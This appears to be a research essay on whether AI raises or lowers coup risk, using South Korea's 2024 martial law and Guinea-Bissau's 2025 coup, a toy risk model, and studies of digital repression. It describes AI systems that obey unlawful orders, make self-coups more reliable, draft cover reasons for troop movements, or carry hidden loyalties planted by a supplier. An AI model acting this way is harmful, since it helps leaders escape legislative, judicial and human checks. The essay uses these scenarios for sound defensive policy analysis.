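The Assembly could end martial law by a majority vote, so its members tried to reach the chamber before the troops could stop them. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, summoned them at once. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, livestreamed his car journey and asked the public to come and help. Both men climbed a fence to get in. By about midnight more than 150 of the 300 members had arrived, enough for a majority. Soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, and The Korea Times (2025) reports that aides and staff built barricades to keep the soldiers out of the main hall.

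Just after 1 a.m. the members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Soldiers would have had to remove 40 of them to prevent a majority. The troops began leaving within minutes, and the government formally lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

### How soldiers and officials behaved

The Constitutional Court later said the Assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Some officers resisted more actively.

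Colonel Kim Moon-sang three times refused permission for helicopters carrying troops to cross Seoul's airspace, starting at 10:46 p.m., because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, puts the delay at 40 minutes. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40 p.m., so without his refusals they might have arrived at about 11, an hour before enough members were there.

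Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out, but he told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) says that the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his men to avoid civilians. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. The corps sent no troops, although other units did.

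All seven lawyers in the counter-intelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Soldiers sent to seize them stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store until the Assembly had voted, according to The Korea Times (2024), and nobody took the servers. But the Constitutional Court found that troops entered the commission's building, where they controlled access, took phones from the staff on duty and photographed the computer system.

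Witnesses also contradict one another, and once the attempt had failed, every officer had a strong reason to remember resisting it. Days after the attempt, the special forces commander, General Kwak Jong-keun, said he had judged an order to drag lawmakers out to be illegal (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). He also said he did not relay it (Michigan Public, 2024). But the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade later testified that Kwak phoned him shortly before 1 a.m., passed on the order and said the troops could cut off the electricity if necessary (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*).

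The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent police to seal off the Assembly but did not carry out an order to arrest its members. A court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

### Yoon's removal and trials

Martial law lasted six hours, but removing Yoon took four months. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, after a first motion had failed, which suspended him from office. Weeks later he used the presidential security service to resist a lawful arrest, but investigators took him into custody in mid-January.

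The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove Yoon, which required six votes. Only eight of its nine seats were filled, and two of those justices were due to retire on 18 April, as Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. After that, the court might have been unable to rule. On 4 April 2025 all eight justices voted to remove him, and Lee won the election that followed.

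In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges found insurrection because he sent troops to stop the Assembly from working. They refused to treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection, because this might deter a president from commanding the army in a real emergency. The ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026), and prosecutors want the death penalty. In a separate case, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July 2026 for offences that included bypassing the cabinet and resisting arrest.

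### Which defences worked

| Defence | Result | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet discussion before martial law | Failed | Ministers having the chance, and the nerve, to object |
| Police unit guarding the Assembly | Failed; its commander received a three-year sentence | Guards who put the Assembly before their police superiors |
| Military lawyers' advice | Partly worked | Commanders willing to listen |
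| Assembly vote to end martial law | Worked in about two and a half hours | Members getting in, and soldiers not dragging them out |
| Removal by the Constitutional Court | Worked in four months | Enough justices in office |

The Assembly's vote was the decisive defence. It fits Singh's theory of coups well, because every soldier in Seoul learned from it, at the same moment, that the others now had a lawful reason to go home. But members could hold the vote only because many people had been slow or unwilling to stop them.

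AI could remove some of that hesitation. Suppose a self-coup needs five groups to act promptly, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five act is 33 per cent (0.8⁵). If AI systems that carry out orders 99 per cent of the time replace all five groups, that chance rises to 95 per cent.

A leader might benefit from AI well before it can replace his soldiers. The Diplomat cites a retired general who said that field commanders received broad directives, such as to occupy the Assembly, but no detailed orders or rules on using force. A planning tool could have drafted clear orders for every unit, along with a plausible reason for the helicopter flight. That might not have persuaded Colonel Kim, but it would have removed his stated reason for refusing.

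South Korea has since made it illegal for soldiers and police to enter the Assembly without the speaker's approval, or for anyone to obstruct its members, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025).

A bolder reform failed in May 2026, when the main conservative party boycotted the vote. The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* describes a draft under which martial law would end at once if parliament voted against it, or failed to approve it within 48 hours. Under the present constitution, a president can prolong martial law by keeping lawmakers out of the chamber so that they can't vote to end it, but the draft would have limited that delay to 48 hours. Yonhap's *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026) reports that Lee was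 still promising a constitutional revision in December 2026, on the second anniversary of martial law.

### Guinea-Bissau's interrupted election

It is less clear who was behind the coup in Guinea-Bissau. The country voted on 23 November 2025, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his challenger, Fernando Dias, claimed victory. Three days later, before officials announced the results, soldiers seized power and stopped the electoral process, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). The electoral commission later said it couldn't finish its work because armed men had taken tally sheets and computers.

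Embaló announced his own overthrow, which made many people suspicious. allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026) reports that the opposition, civil society groups and observers suspected him of arranging the coup to avoid defeat. He has always denied it. In December 2023 he had already dissolved a parliament that the opposition controlled, citing an alleged coup attempt. After the 2025 coup, the country adopted a new constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency, which would have suited him if he was planning to return.

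Later events suggest that he was not in control, at least by then. *Guinea-Bissau military leaders bar ousted president's return* (Polity, 2026) reports that when Embaló tried to come back for the election due in December 2026, the junta barred him on security grounds. The junta also removed his allies from the army and government. This weakens the accusation but doesn't disprove it, because generals who took power on his behalf could have decided to keep it. If he arranged the coup, it was a self-coup that went wrong; otherwise it was an ordinary coup that came at a convenient time for a president who may have been losing.

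Either way, the soldiers could hide the result by seizing records from one institution. Election officials could make this much harder by giving signed copies of each polling station's count to every party, a court and foreign observers on the night of the vote. An AI system could add up photographs of thousands of tally sheets within hours, though people would need to check the totals. These measures would have shown everyone who had won, though they wouldn't have put the winner in office.

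### Safeguards against an unlawful leader

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for a future in which AI does much of the work of governments and armies. Many of these rules would also suit the simpler planning tools that governments can buy now.

The first step is to give legislatures and courts continuity plans that don't depend on the executive. In Seoul, members relied on the speaker's summons, a livestream and a fence they could climb. A legislature's plan could name a second meeting place, settle in advance whether members may vote remotely, and put the building's guards under the speaker's command. A court's plan could include a rule for filling vacancies before the court risks having too few judges to decide a case.

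These bodies also need their own AI tools, so that parliament's lawyers can answer a president's legal arguments as fast as his staff can generate them. Davidson and colleagues want AI that is good at strategy to be widely available. If that is too dangerous, they would still share it with people such as auditors and representatives of every political party, so that no leader has it alone.

Buying from several suppliers also helps, but Davidson and colleagues warn that if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their products, that company could still plant a hidden loyalty in each product.

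The next step is to decide whose orders a system accepts. Davidson and colleagues suggest that each officer could control only a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would still need human subordinates to pass on his orders. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only after several people approved, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This would deny an unlawful leader the forces most likely to obey him. But it would also stop a lawful government from using such weapons against a coup, which is the main reason to build an automated guard. A democracy with a reliable army would probably be better off with this rule, but a leader who fears his army would be very unlikely to accept it.

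Systems should also refuse unlawful orders. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, and the robots obey some illegal orders. To avoid this, developers need to settle the priority in advance, and several independent groups need to test the system in a wide range of invented crises.

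People outside the executive should be able to read the logs. After declaring martial law, Yoon falsified the official proclamation to hide that he had bypassed the cabinet, then destroyed it. This would have been much harder if the Assembly had automatically received a copy of every such document. Davidson and colleagues also want reviewers to examine patterns of use over many sessions, because a single request for help with a coup may look like ordinary legal or political work.

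A leader strong enough to attempt a self-coup might scrap these rules first. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think the rules would still help. Some rules are hard for a leader to remove alone because other powerful people benefit from them. Many leaders might also try to seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder would prevent some attempts. Leaders who don't know who will hold power next also have a reason to limit what anyone can do with it.

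The last argument is weak for a leader who doesn't intend to leave office. Davidson and colleagues also rely on a supplier's contract terms, noting that a government can't change them on its own. But the dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows that officials can try to replace a supplier whose terms they dislike.

### Delay, contested law and captured reviewers

Requiring approval could delay a lawful government in an emergency. If rebels had been holding the Assembly and loyal troops had been flying in to free it, Colonel Kim's refusals could have been disastrous. But he was asking what the flight was for, and a lawful government could have answered in a sentence. Few real emergencies require a president to arrest legislators, so rules can also require a second approval for arresting them or closing a television station, while letting guards defend a building at once.

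The law may also be unclear while an incumbent is trying to seize power. South Korean presidents have the power to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took 111 days to reject Yoon's reasons for using it. An AI system instructed only to follow the law would have had to guess how the court would rule.

Narrower rules are easier to apply. South Korea's martial law act protects legislators from arrest unless police catch them committing a crime, so an order to drag them out of the chamber was unlawful even if the declaration was valid. A system that refused to help anyone stop a legislature from meeting would have blocked Yoon's most serious offence without judging the rest of his case. But a leader can look for a route that no narrow rule covers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some steps towards a coup may not be illegal, and that very cautious rules could make systems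 less useful and give leaders an excuse to drop them.

The hardest problem is a leader who controls the reviewers. If he appoints the auditors and the military's lawyers, he can replace those who object. The American dismissals Brooks describes included senior military lawyers, and lawyers helped slow Yoon's attempt. Dividing oversight between parties, courts and outside auditors makes it harder to capture, but only if those bodies are already independent. Davidson and colleagues designed their safeguards for democracies, and under a junta like Guinea-Bissau's there may be no independent body to receive the logs.

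### Four questions for any defensive programme

Before a government adopts a new defence against coups, legislators could ask whom it protects, who can activate it, who can stop it and when it expires. They should answer each question assuming that the leader himself is breaking the law.

| Programme | Whom it protects | Who can activate it | Who can stop it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
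| South Korean martial law | The country, in a war or similar emergency | The president, after a cabinet discussion | A majority of the Assembly | No fixed date |
| The same power under the failed amendment | The country | The president | A majority of the Assembly | After 48 hours without approval |
| Guinea-Bissau's military transition | The junta, in practice | The junta | The junta | After one year at first, now about three |
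| An automated guard that obeys only the president | The president | The president | The president | Never |

The written answers may not match what happens. South Korea's cabinet was supposed to discuss martial law before Yoon declared it, but he avoided a real discussion. A determined leader can get past a check on activating a programme, so the power to stop it is probably the most important of the four.

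An expiry date does little to limit a power if the people using that power can extend the date. Guinea-Bissau's junta promised a one-year transition, but on the first anniversary of the coup, its leader, General Horta Inta-a, moved the elections to 26 November 2028 by decree.

The same questions apply to software. An AI system that screens officers for signs of a plot would be fairly hard to misuse if a judge had to approve each search, a committee with opposition members could suspend it, and its funding ended after two years unless parliament renewed it. If only the president's office could start and stop the searches, the president could use the same software to find the officers most likely to refuse an unlawful order.

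## Whether the government's gain offsets the plotters'

AI could help a government find more plots and defeat more of the coup attempts it doesn't detect in advance, but it could also make plotters more willing to attempt a coup. A simple model can show how large the government's gain would have to be to offset the plotters'.

### A model of yearly risk

A government loses power to a coup if a plot forms, the security services fail to break it up, and the attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three chances gives the risk for a single year:

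yearly risk of a successful coup = *a* × (1 − *d*) × *s*

Here *a* is the chance that a plot forms, *d* is the chance that the government breaks it up before launch, and *s* is the chance that a launched attempt succeeds. The figures in the table are invented.

| Who has useful AI | *a* | *d* | *s* | Attempt in a given year | Successful coup in a given year | Successful coup within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
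| Nobody | 10% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Only the government | 10% | 70% | 35% | 3% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Only the plotters | 15% | 45% | 60% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Both | 15% | 65% | 45% | 5.3% | 2.4% | 21% |

Either side gains a lot from having AI alone, but the effects almost cancel out when both have it. Plots become 1.5 times as common, but the share that escape detection falls from 50 to 35 per cent, so attempts rise by 5 per cent (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The success rate of those attempts falls by a tenth, so the risk of a successful coup falls by only about 5 per cent (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945).

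That margin is too small to rely on. If the other two figures stay the same, the government's gain disappears once *a* passes about 16 per cent (0.025 ÷ (0.35 × 0.45)), *d* falls from 65 to just under 63 per cent, or *s* rises from 45 to 48 per cent. Nobody can estimate these chances to within two or three percentage points, so nobody can say which side would come out ahead in a case like this. A government with sole use of AI has much more room for error, since *a* would have to rise from 10 to about 24 per cent to cancel its gain.

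The value of better detection depends on how good detection already is. Raising *d* from 50 to 65 per cent cuts the number of plots that escape by 30 per cent. The same 15-point rise would cut that number by 75 per cent for a government that already caught 80 per cent of plots, but by only 17 per cent for one that caught 10 per cent. This seems to favour states with good intelligence services, although they would find the rise harder to achieve because the plots they still miss are probably the best hidden.

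### How the baseline compares with real coups

The invented baseline is fairly close to the record in some coup-prone regions. *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004* counts 44 successful coups, 43 failed ones and at least 82 plots in sixteen states. If all the coups also began as plots, about 49 per cent of plots were never launched, and 51 per cent of those launched succeeded.

*African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003) lists 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots across sub-Saharan Africa. Both *d* and *s* are about 43 per cent. There were 327 events over 46 years in 48 states, or roughly 15 per 100 country-years. The true rate would be a little higher because many of these states were not independent in 1956.

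The Cline Center's worldwide register gives a similar success rate but a much lower value for *d*, since conspiracies make up only 24 per cent of its events. In any dataset, *d* is the weakest of the three estimates, because records of failed plots are unreliable and some groups give up without anyone stopping them, as Colonel Ma'aji says he did in 2023.

In the data that Choulis and colleagues used, coup attempts occurred in about 2.5 per cent of country-years, half the 5 per cent assumed in the invented country's baseline. Halving *a* in every row of the table would halve every yearly risk without changing which side gains.

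### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats its three chances as separate, but each can affect the others. Better detection may discourage weak plots, which would lower *a* but raise the success rate among the remaining attempts. A new defence can also provoke the people it is meant to deter. De Bruin found this with some new security forces, and arresting innocent officers could have the same effect.

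Plotters may also act early because they fear discovery. Suppose both sides have AI, and one in five of the plots that the government would otherwise have stopped goes ahead before it can make arrests. If these hurried attempts have a 25 per cent chance of success, they add about 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk (0.15 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.25). The total rises from 2.4 to 2.9 per cent, which is worse than if neither side had AI. The gain would disappear even if only one in 18 of these plots went ahead early. A government that alerts suspects before it is ready to arrest them could therefore lose much of the benefit of better detection.

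A larger omission is the self-coup. Suppose a leader has a 1 per cent chance each year of trying to seize unlawful power, and half of such attempts succeed. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the baseline, for a total risk of 3.0 per cent. Now suppose the government's AI tools double the chance of an attempt and raise the success rate to 70 per cent, so that self-coups add 1.4 points. If only the government has AI, the total still falls to about 2.5 per cent. If both sides have it, the total rises to about 3.8 per cent, because the added risk of a self-coup outweighs a slight fall in the risk of a coup by officers.

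The formula also counts every successful coup as equally bad. A defence that makes coups rarer but turns more of them into civil wars would look like an improvement.

### When each side reacts to the other

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) presents a model with nearly the same structure, except that each side responds to the other. Its authoritarian government faces mass opposition rather than a coup. The government decides how much effort to put into preventing the opposition from organising, and the opposition decides how much to put into mobilising people. The government falls if prevention fails and mobilisation then succeeds. Better technology makes both prevention and mobilisation easier.

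The government puts more effort into prevention when it expects the opposition to try harder. The opposition tries less hard when it expects more prevention, because its work is more likely to be wasted. As a result, better technology always leads to more prevention in this model, even when the technology helps only the opposition.

In the paper's worked example, *r* is both the government's effort and its chance of stopping the opposition early. Similarly, *p* is both the opposition's effort and its chance of success if prevention fails. At technology level *t*, these efforts cost *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government's best choice is *r* = *tp*, and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving the two equations together gives

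*r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²),

so the chance that the government falls, (1 − *r*) × *p*, is *t*/(1 + *t*²)².

| Technology level, *t* | Government stops the opposition early | Opposition succeeds if not stopped | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

The government is in the most danger when *t* is about 0.58. By then technology has made it much easier for the opposition to organise, but prevention still fails three times out of four. Further progress helps the government, partly because the opposition starts to give up. If coups worked the same way, AI might at first make them more likely to succeed and later make them rarer.

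However, the result assumes that both sides have equally good technology. Under the same equations, the government has a 22 per cent chance of falling if both sides' technology starts at 0.25. That chance rises to 64 per cent if only the opposition advances to 1, and drops to 25 per cent when the government catches up. The paper points out that activists often learn to use a new technology before government bureaucracies do. Slow government procurement could give plotters with an open-weight model a similar head start.

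The model also treats the government as a single decision-maker, which is a more serious problem for coups than for protests. The official in charge of preventing a coup may be one of the plotters, so spending more on prevention could help the plot.

### Studies of digital tools and survival

Several studies have compared countries' use of digital tools with the survival of their governments. They mostly cover censorship, surveillance and disinformation, so they are only indirect evidence about AI planning tools.

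*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) examines dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. Its index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of six practices, such as monitoring social media and shutting down the internet. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest the next year fell by four to six percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent. The study compares different years of the same regime, so permanent differences between countries don't explain the result.

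The evidence on survival is weaker. Regimes that scored one unit higher on digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. Frantz and colleagues also found almost no change in a regime's risk of collapse as it increased its own digital repression. This comparison within a single regime is closer to the choice a government faces when it considers buying a tool.

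Coups brought down about a third of the dictatorships that fell from 1946 to 2000, but only about 9 per cent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. The study's sample contains 41 collapses, so perhaps four were coups, far too few to show whether digital tools affect coups in particular. Fewer protests might help a ruler keep his officers loyal, since large crowds can persuade them that he will lose power, but the study didn't test this.

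Frantz and colleagues also found that increases in digital repression went along with more torture and political killing. They think digital tools help a regime choose its targets, so it uses them alongside violence rather than in place of it. If the targets include officers, the tools might catch some plotters while giving others a stronger reason to act.

*Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) focuses more closely on elites. Yoo and Moon analysed 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014 and found that autocrats were more likely to survive when their regimes used online disinformation more actively. They argue that disinformation helps a ruler justify purges and keeps rivals within the elite from organising. This is plausible, since a false story that a popular general takes bribes could make other officers reluctant to follow him. But the study measures rulers'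 survival in general, and a ruler who is already secure may find it easier to run a disinformation campaign.

AI surveillance may change who holds power inside a regime. In *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, Martínez Pérez (2026) combined an index of AI surveillance with data on political parties in 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023. Regimes that adopted AI surveillance tended to end up with smaller ruling coalitions, more united ruling parties and more personal rule. Martínez Pérez argues that officials who know they are being watched hide their opinions and talk less to one another, which makes it harder for them to act together against the ruler.

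That could make a coup harder to organise. But the ruler could also hear less of the truth, and a smaller coalition leaves a larger number of powerful people outside it with a grievance. If several security agencies have surveillance tools, they may use them against one another, so the struggle between factions could get worse even if the risk of a coup falls.

Disinformation may also make self-coups more likely. Sato and Wiebrecht (2024), in *Disinformation and Regime Survival*, studied 148 countries from 2000 to 2022. In autocracies, the estimated yearly chance that a period of democratisation would begin was about 10 per cent at the lowest level of government disinformation and close to zero at the highest. In democracies, the estimated yearly chance that a sustained decline in democracy would begin rose with government disinformation, from close to zero at the lowest level to about 7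 per cent at the highest.

Such a decline isn't necessarily a self-coup, and a leader who plans to weaken democracy may spread disinformation as part of the same plan. The result for democracies also disappeared in one of Sato and Wiebrecht's checks, which modeled how long each democracy lasts before a decline begins. Still, the study is a reason to include the incumbent in any estimate of risk, because a tool that makes an autocrat's rule more stable may also help an elected leader become an autocrat.

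### Whether coup-proofing only buys time

A ruler who faces a lower risk of a coup each year may still fall to one eventually. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became less frequent, but rulers also stayed in office longer, and their risk of falling to a coup at some point during their tenure stayed constant. He concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers more time, but that officers' general readiness to stage a coup remains high.

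Powell's doctoral thesis concludes, more favourably, that coup-proofing does prevent coups. The two findings may be compatible, because a ruler who faces less danger each year can stay in office longer. At the invented baseline of 2.5 per cent a year, the risk over ten years is 22 per cent. If AI cut the yearly risk to 1.05 per cent, as in the government-only case, the ruler would reach the same total risk after 24 years. The extra 14 years would probably benefit him, but his country would still face the prospect of a coup at the end of them.

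Albrecht also found that plotters tend to strike just after power changes hands or when a ruler has been in office so long that he has become a lame duck. A single yearly value for *a* hides this pattern. A new leader may need a planning tool most in his first few months, but that is also when he has the least reason to trust the staff who run it and when their records of who holds which post are changing fastest. After 30 years the records may be excellent, but officers have started to think about who comes next, and software can't make an old ruler's promises of future promotion more believable.

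### The case for a lasting government advantage

A government already has the advantage in records and rehearsal, and AI also lets it carry out surveillance with fewer people. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that communist East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could build such a network, but many can now buy surveillance technology abroad and train a small group of officials to use it.

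A surveillance system may also deter people even if it doesn't work, as long as they believe it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether the guard is watching them. An officer who thinks software reads every message may never sound out a friend about a coup. If the bluff reduced *a* from 10 to 7 per cent without improving detection, the baseline risk would fall from 2.5 to about 1.8 per cent.

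The bluff can fail once people see the system make mistakes, and officers may see them sooner than civilians because some officers work in the agencies that run it. People who hid their opinions out of fear may also have misled the ruler about their loyalty. Deterrence still benefits the government while it lasts, and better AI would make the bluff more convincing by making it partly true.

The strongest reason to expect a lasting advantage for the government is that plotters still have to recruit officers who command troops, so the government will have informers to listen to and messages to intercept.

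### The case for plotters

Plotters can choose when to act, while a government must always be ready. An AI tool could help plotters compare dates and prepare alternatives.

The government's advantage may also shrink over time. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect states to have the edge when surveillance systems are new, because they are expensive and need central coordination. People later find ways around them and get better tools of their own.

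AI surveillance has already failed to prevent some large challenges to a regime. Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. The case suggests that when surveillance fails to prevent a challenge, a regime's survival still depends on armed men who will obey its orders, and these are the men a coup plotter tries to win over. It isn't evidence that plotters can hide from AI, because mass protests are much easier to see than a coup plot.

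This argument is weaker if plotters judge their own chances poorly. An AI model with no information about the mood in the barracks could give them false confidence. In the formula, that would raise *a* while lowering *s*, and more plotters would end up in prison. The extra attempts would still be bad for the government, because even a failed coup attempt can kill people and damage an army.

### A limited comparison with cyber conflict

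Researchers have discussed AI's effect on attackers and defenders in much more detail for computer networks than for coups. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI might change each one. He found that AI seems likely to help attackers in some respects, help defenders in others, and leave some things unchanged.

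Many of the arguments have parallels in coups. Attackers choose when to strike, and defenders have more bureaucracy. But defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, much as a government decides where its guards sleep and who may enter the armoury. Lohn also notes that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because they already have access. This is probably the closest parallel, since most coup plotters are insiders too.

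The comparison fails because coup plotters are less able than hackers to try again after a failure. A hacker can often launch another attack within minutes, so a defender who stops 99 attacks out of 100 may still lose. After a failed coup, the colonel who led it will probably be dead, in prison or abroad. His government may face other plotters later, but not thousands of attempts a day.

AI can also practise hacking in a way it can't practise coups. Developers can quickly and clearly tell when an attack works, so they can train a model on thousands of results. There have been only a few hundred coup attempts since 1950, in very different armies, and no simulation can reproduce what real officers believe about one another. Rapid progress in AI hacking is therefore poor evidence of similar progress in planning coups. AI hacking matters more directly if plotters use it to break into the government's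 systems.

Lohn asks how AI would shift the present balance between attackers and defenders, rather than which side has the upper hand overall. This distinction is useful for coups as well. A well-run democracy with a loyal army could lose some ground to plotters and still be very hard to overthrow, while a weak junta could gain a lot from AI and remain in danger.

### Why the answer may differ between countries

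Owning digital technology doesn't determine how a government uses it. In a comparison of 83 non-democratic regimes, Daminov notes that some technologically developed autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some less developed ones use it far more. The quality of a government's AI model may likewise be a poor predictor of how well it can stop a coup.

The same model could have very different effects on three governments that start from the baseline of 2.5 per cent. In each case, plotters have an open-weight model. All the figures, including the baseline, are invented.

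| Government | *a* | *d* | *s* | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has accurate records, rehearses its plans and limits access | 12% | 65% | 40% | 1.7% |
| Has poor records and adopts AI slowly | 15% | 52% | 55% | 4.0% |
| Has a disloyal faction in the agency that runs the tool | 15% | 35% | 65% | 6.3% |

The well-organised government benefits because its staff can check the tool's output and act on it. Plotters gain some confidence from their own model, but they can't see the government's latest plan. In the second country, the tool relies on wrong telephone numbers and outdated duty lists, so plotters gain more from AI than the government does.

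In the third country, the faction can bury warnings about its own members and read the response plan. The government would be safer without the tool, and upgrading it could make matters worse because the faction would get the upgrade too. Before buying a better model, this government would need to give control of the tool to people outside the agency. But a leader who doesn't know about the faction has no obvious reason to do that, and the reports that might warn him come from the agency.
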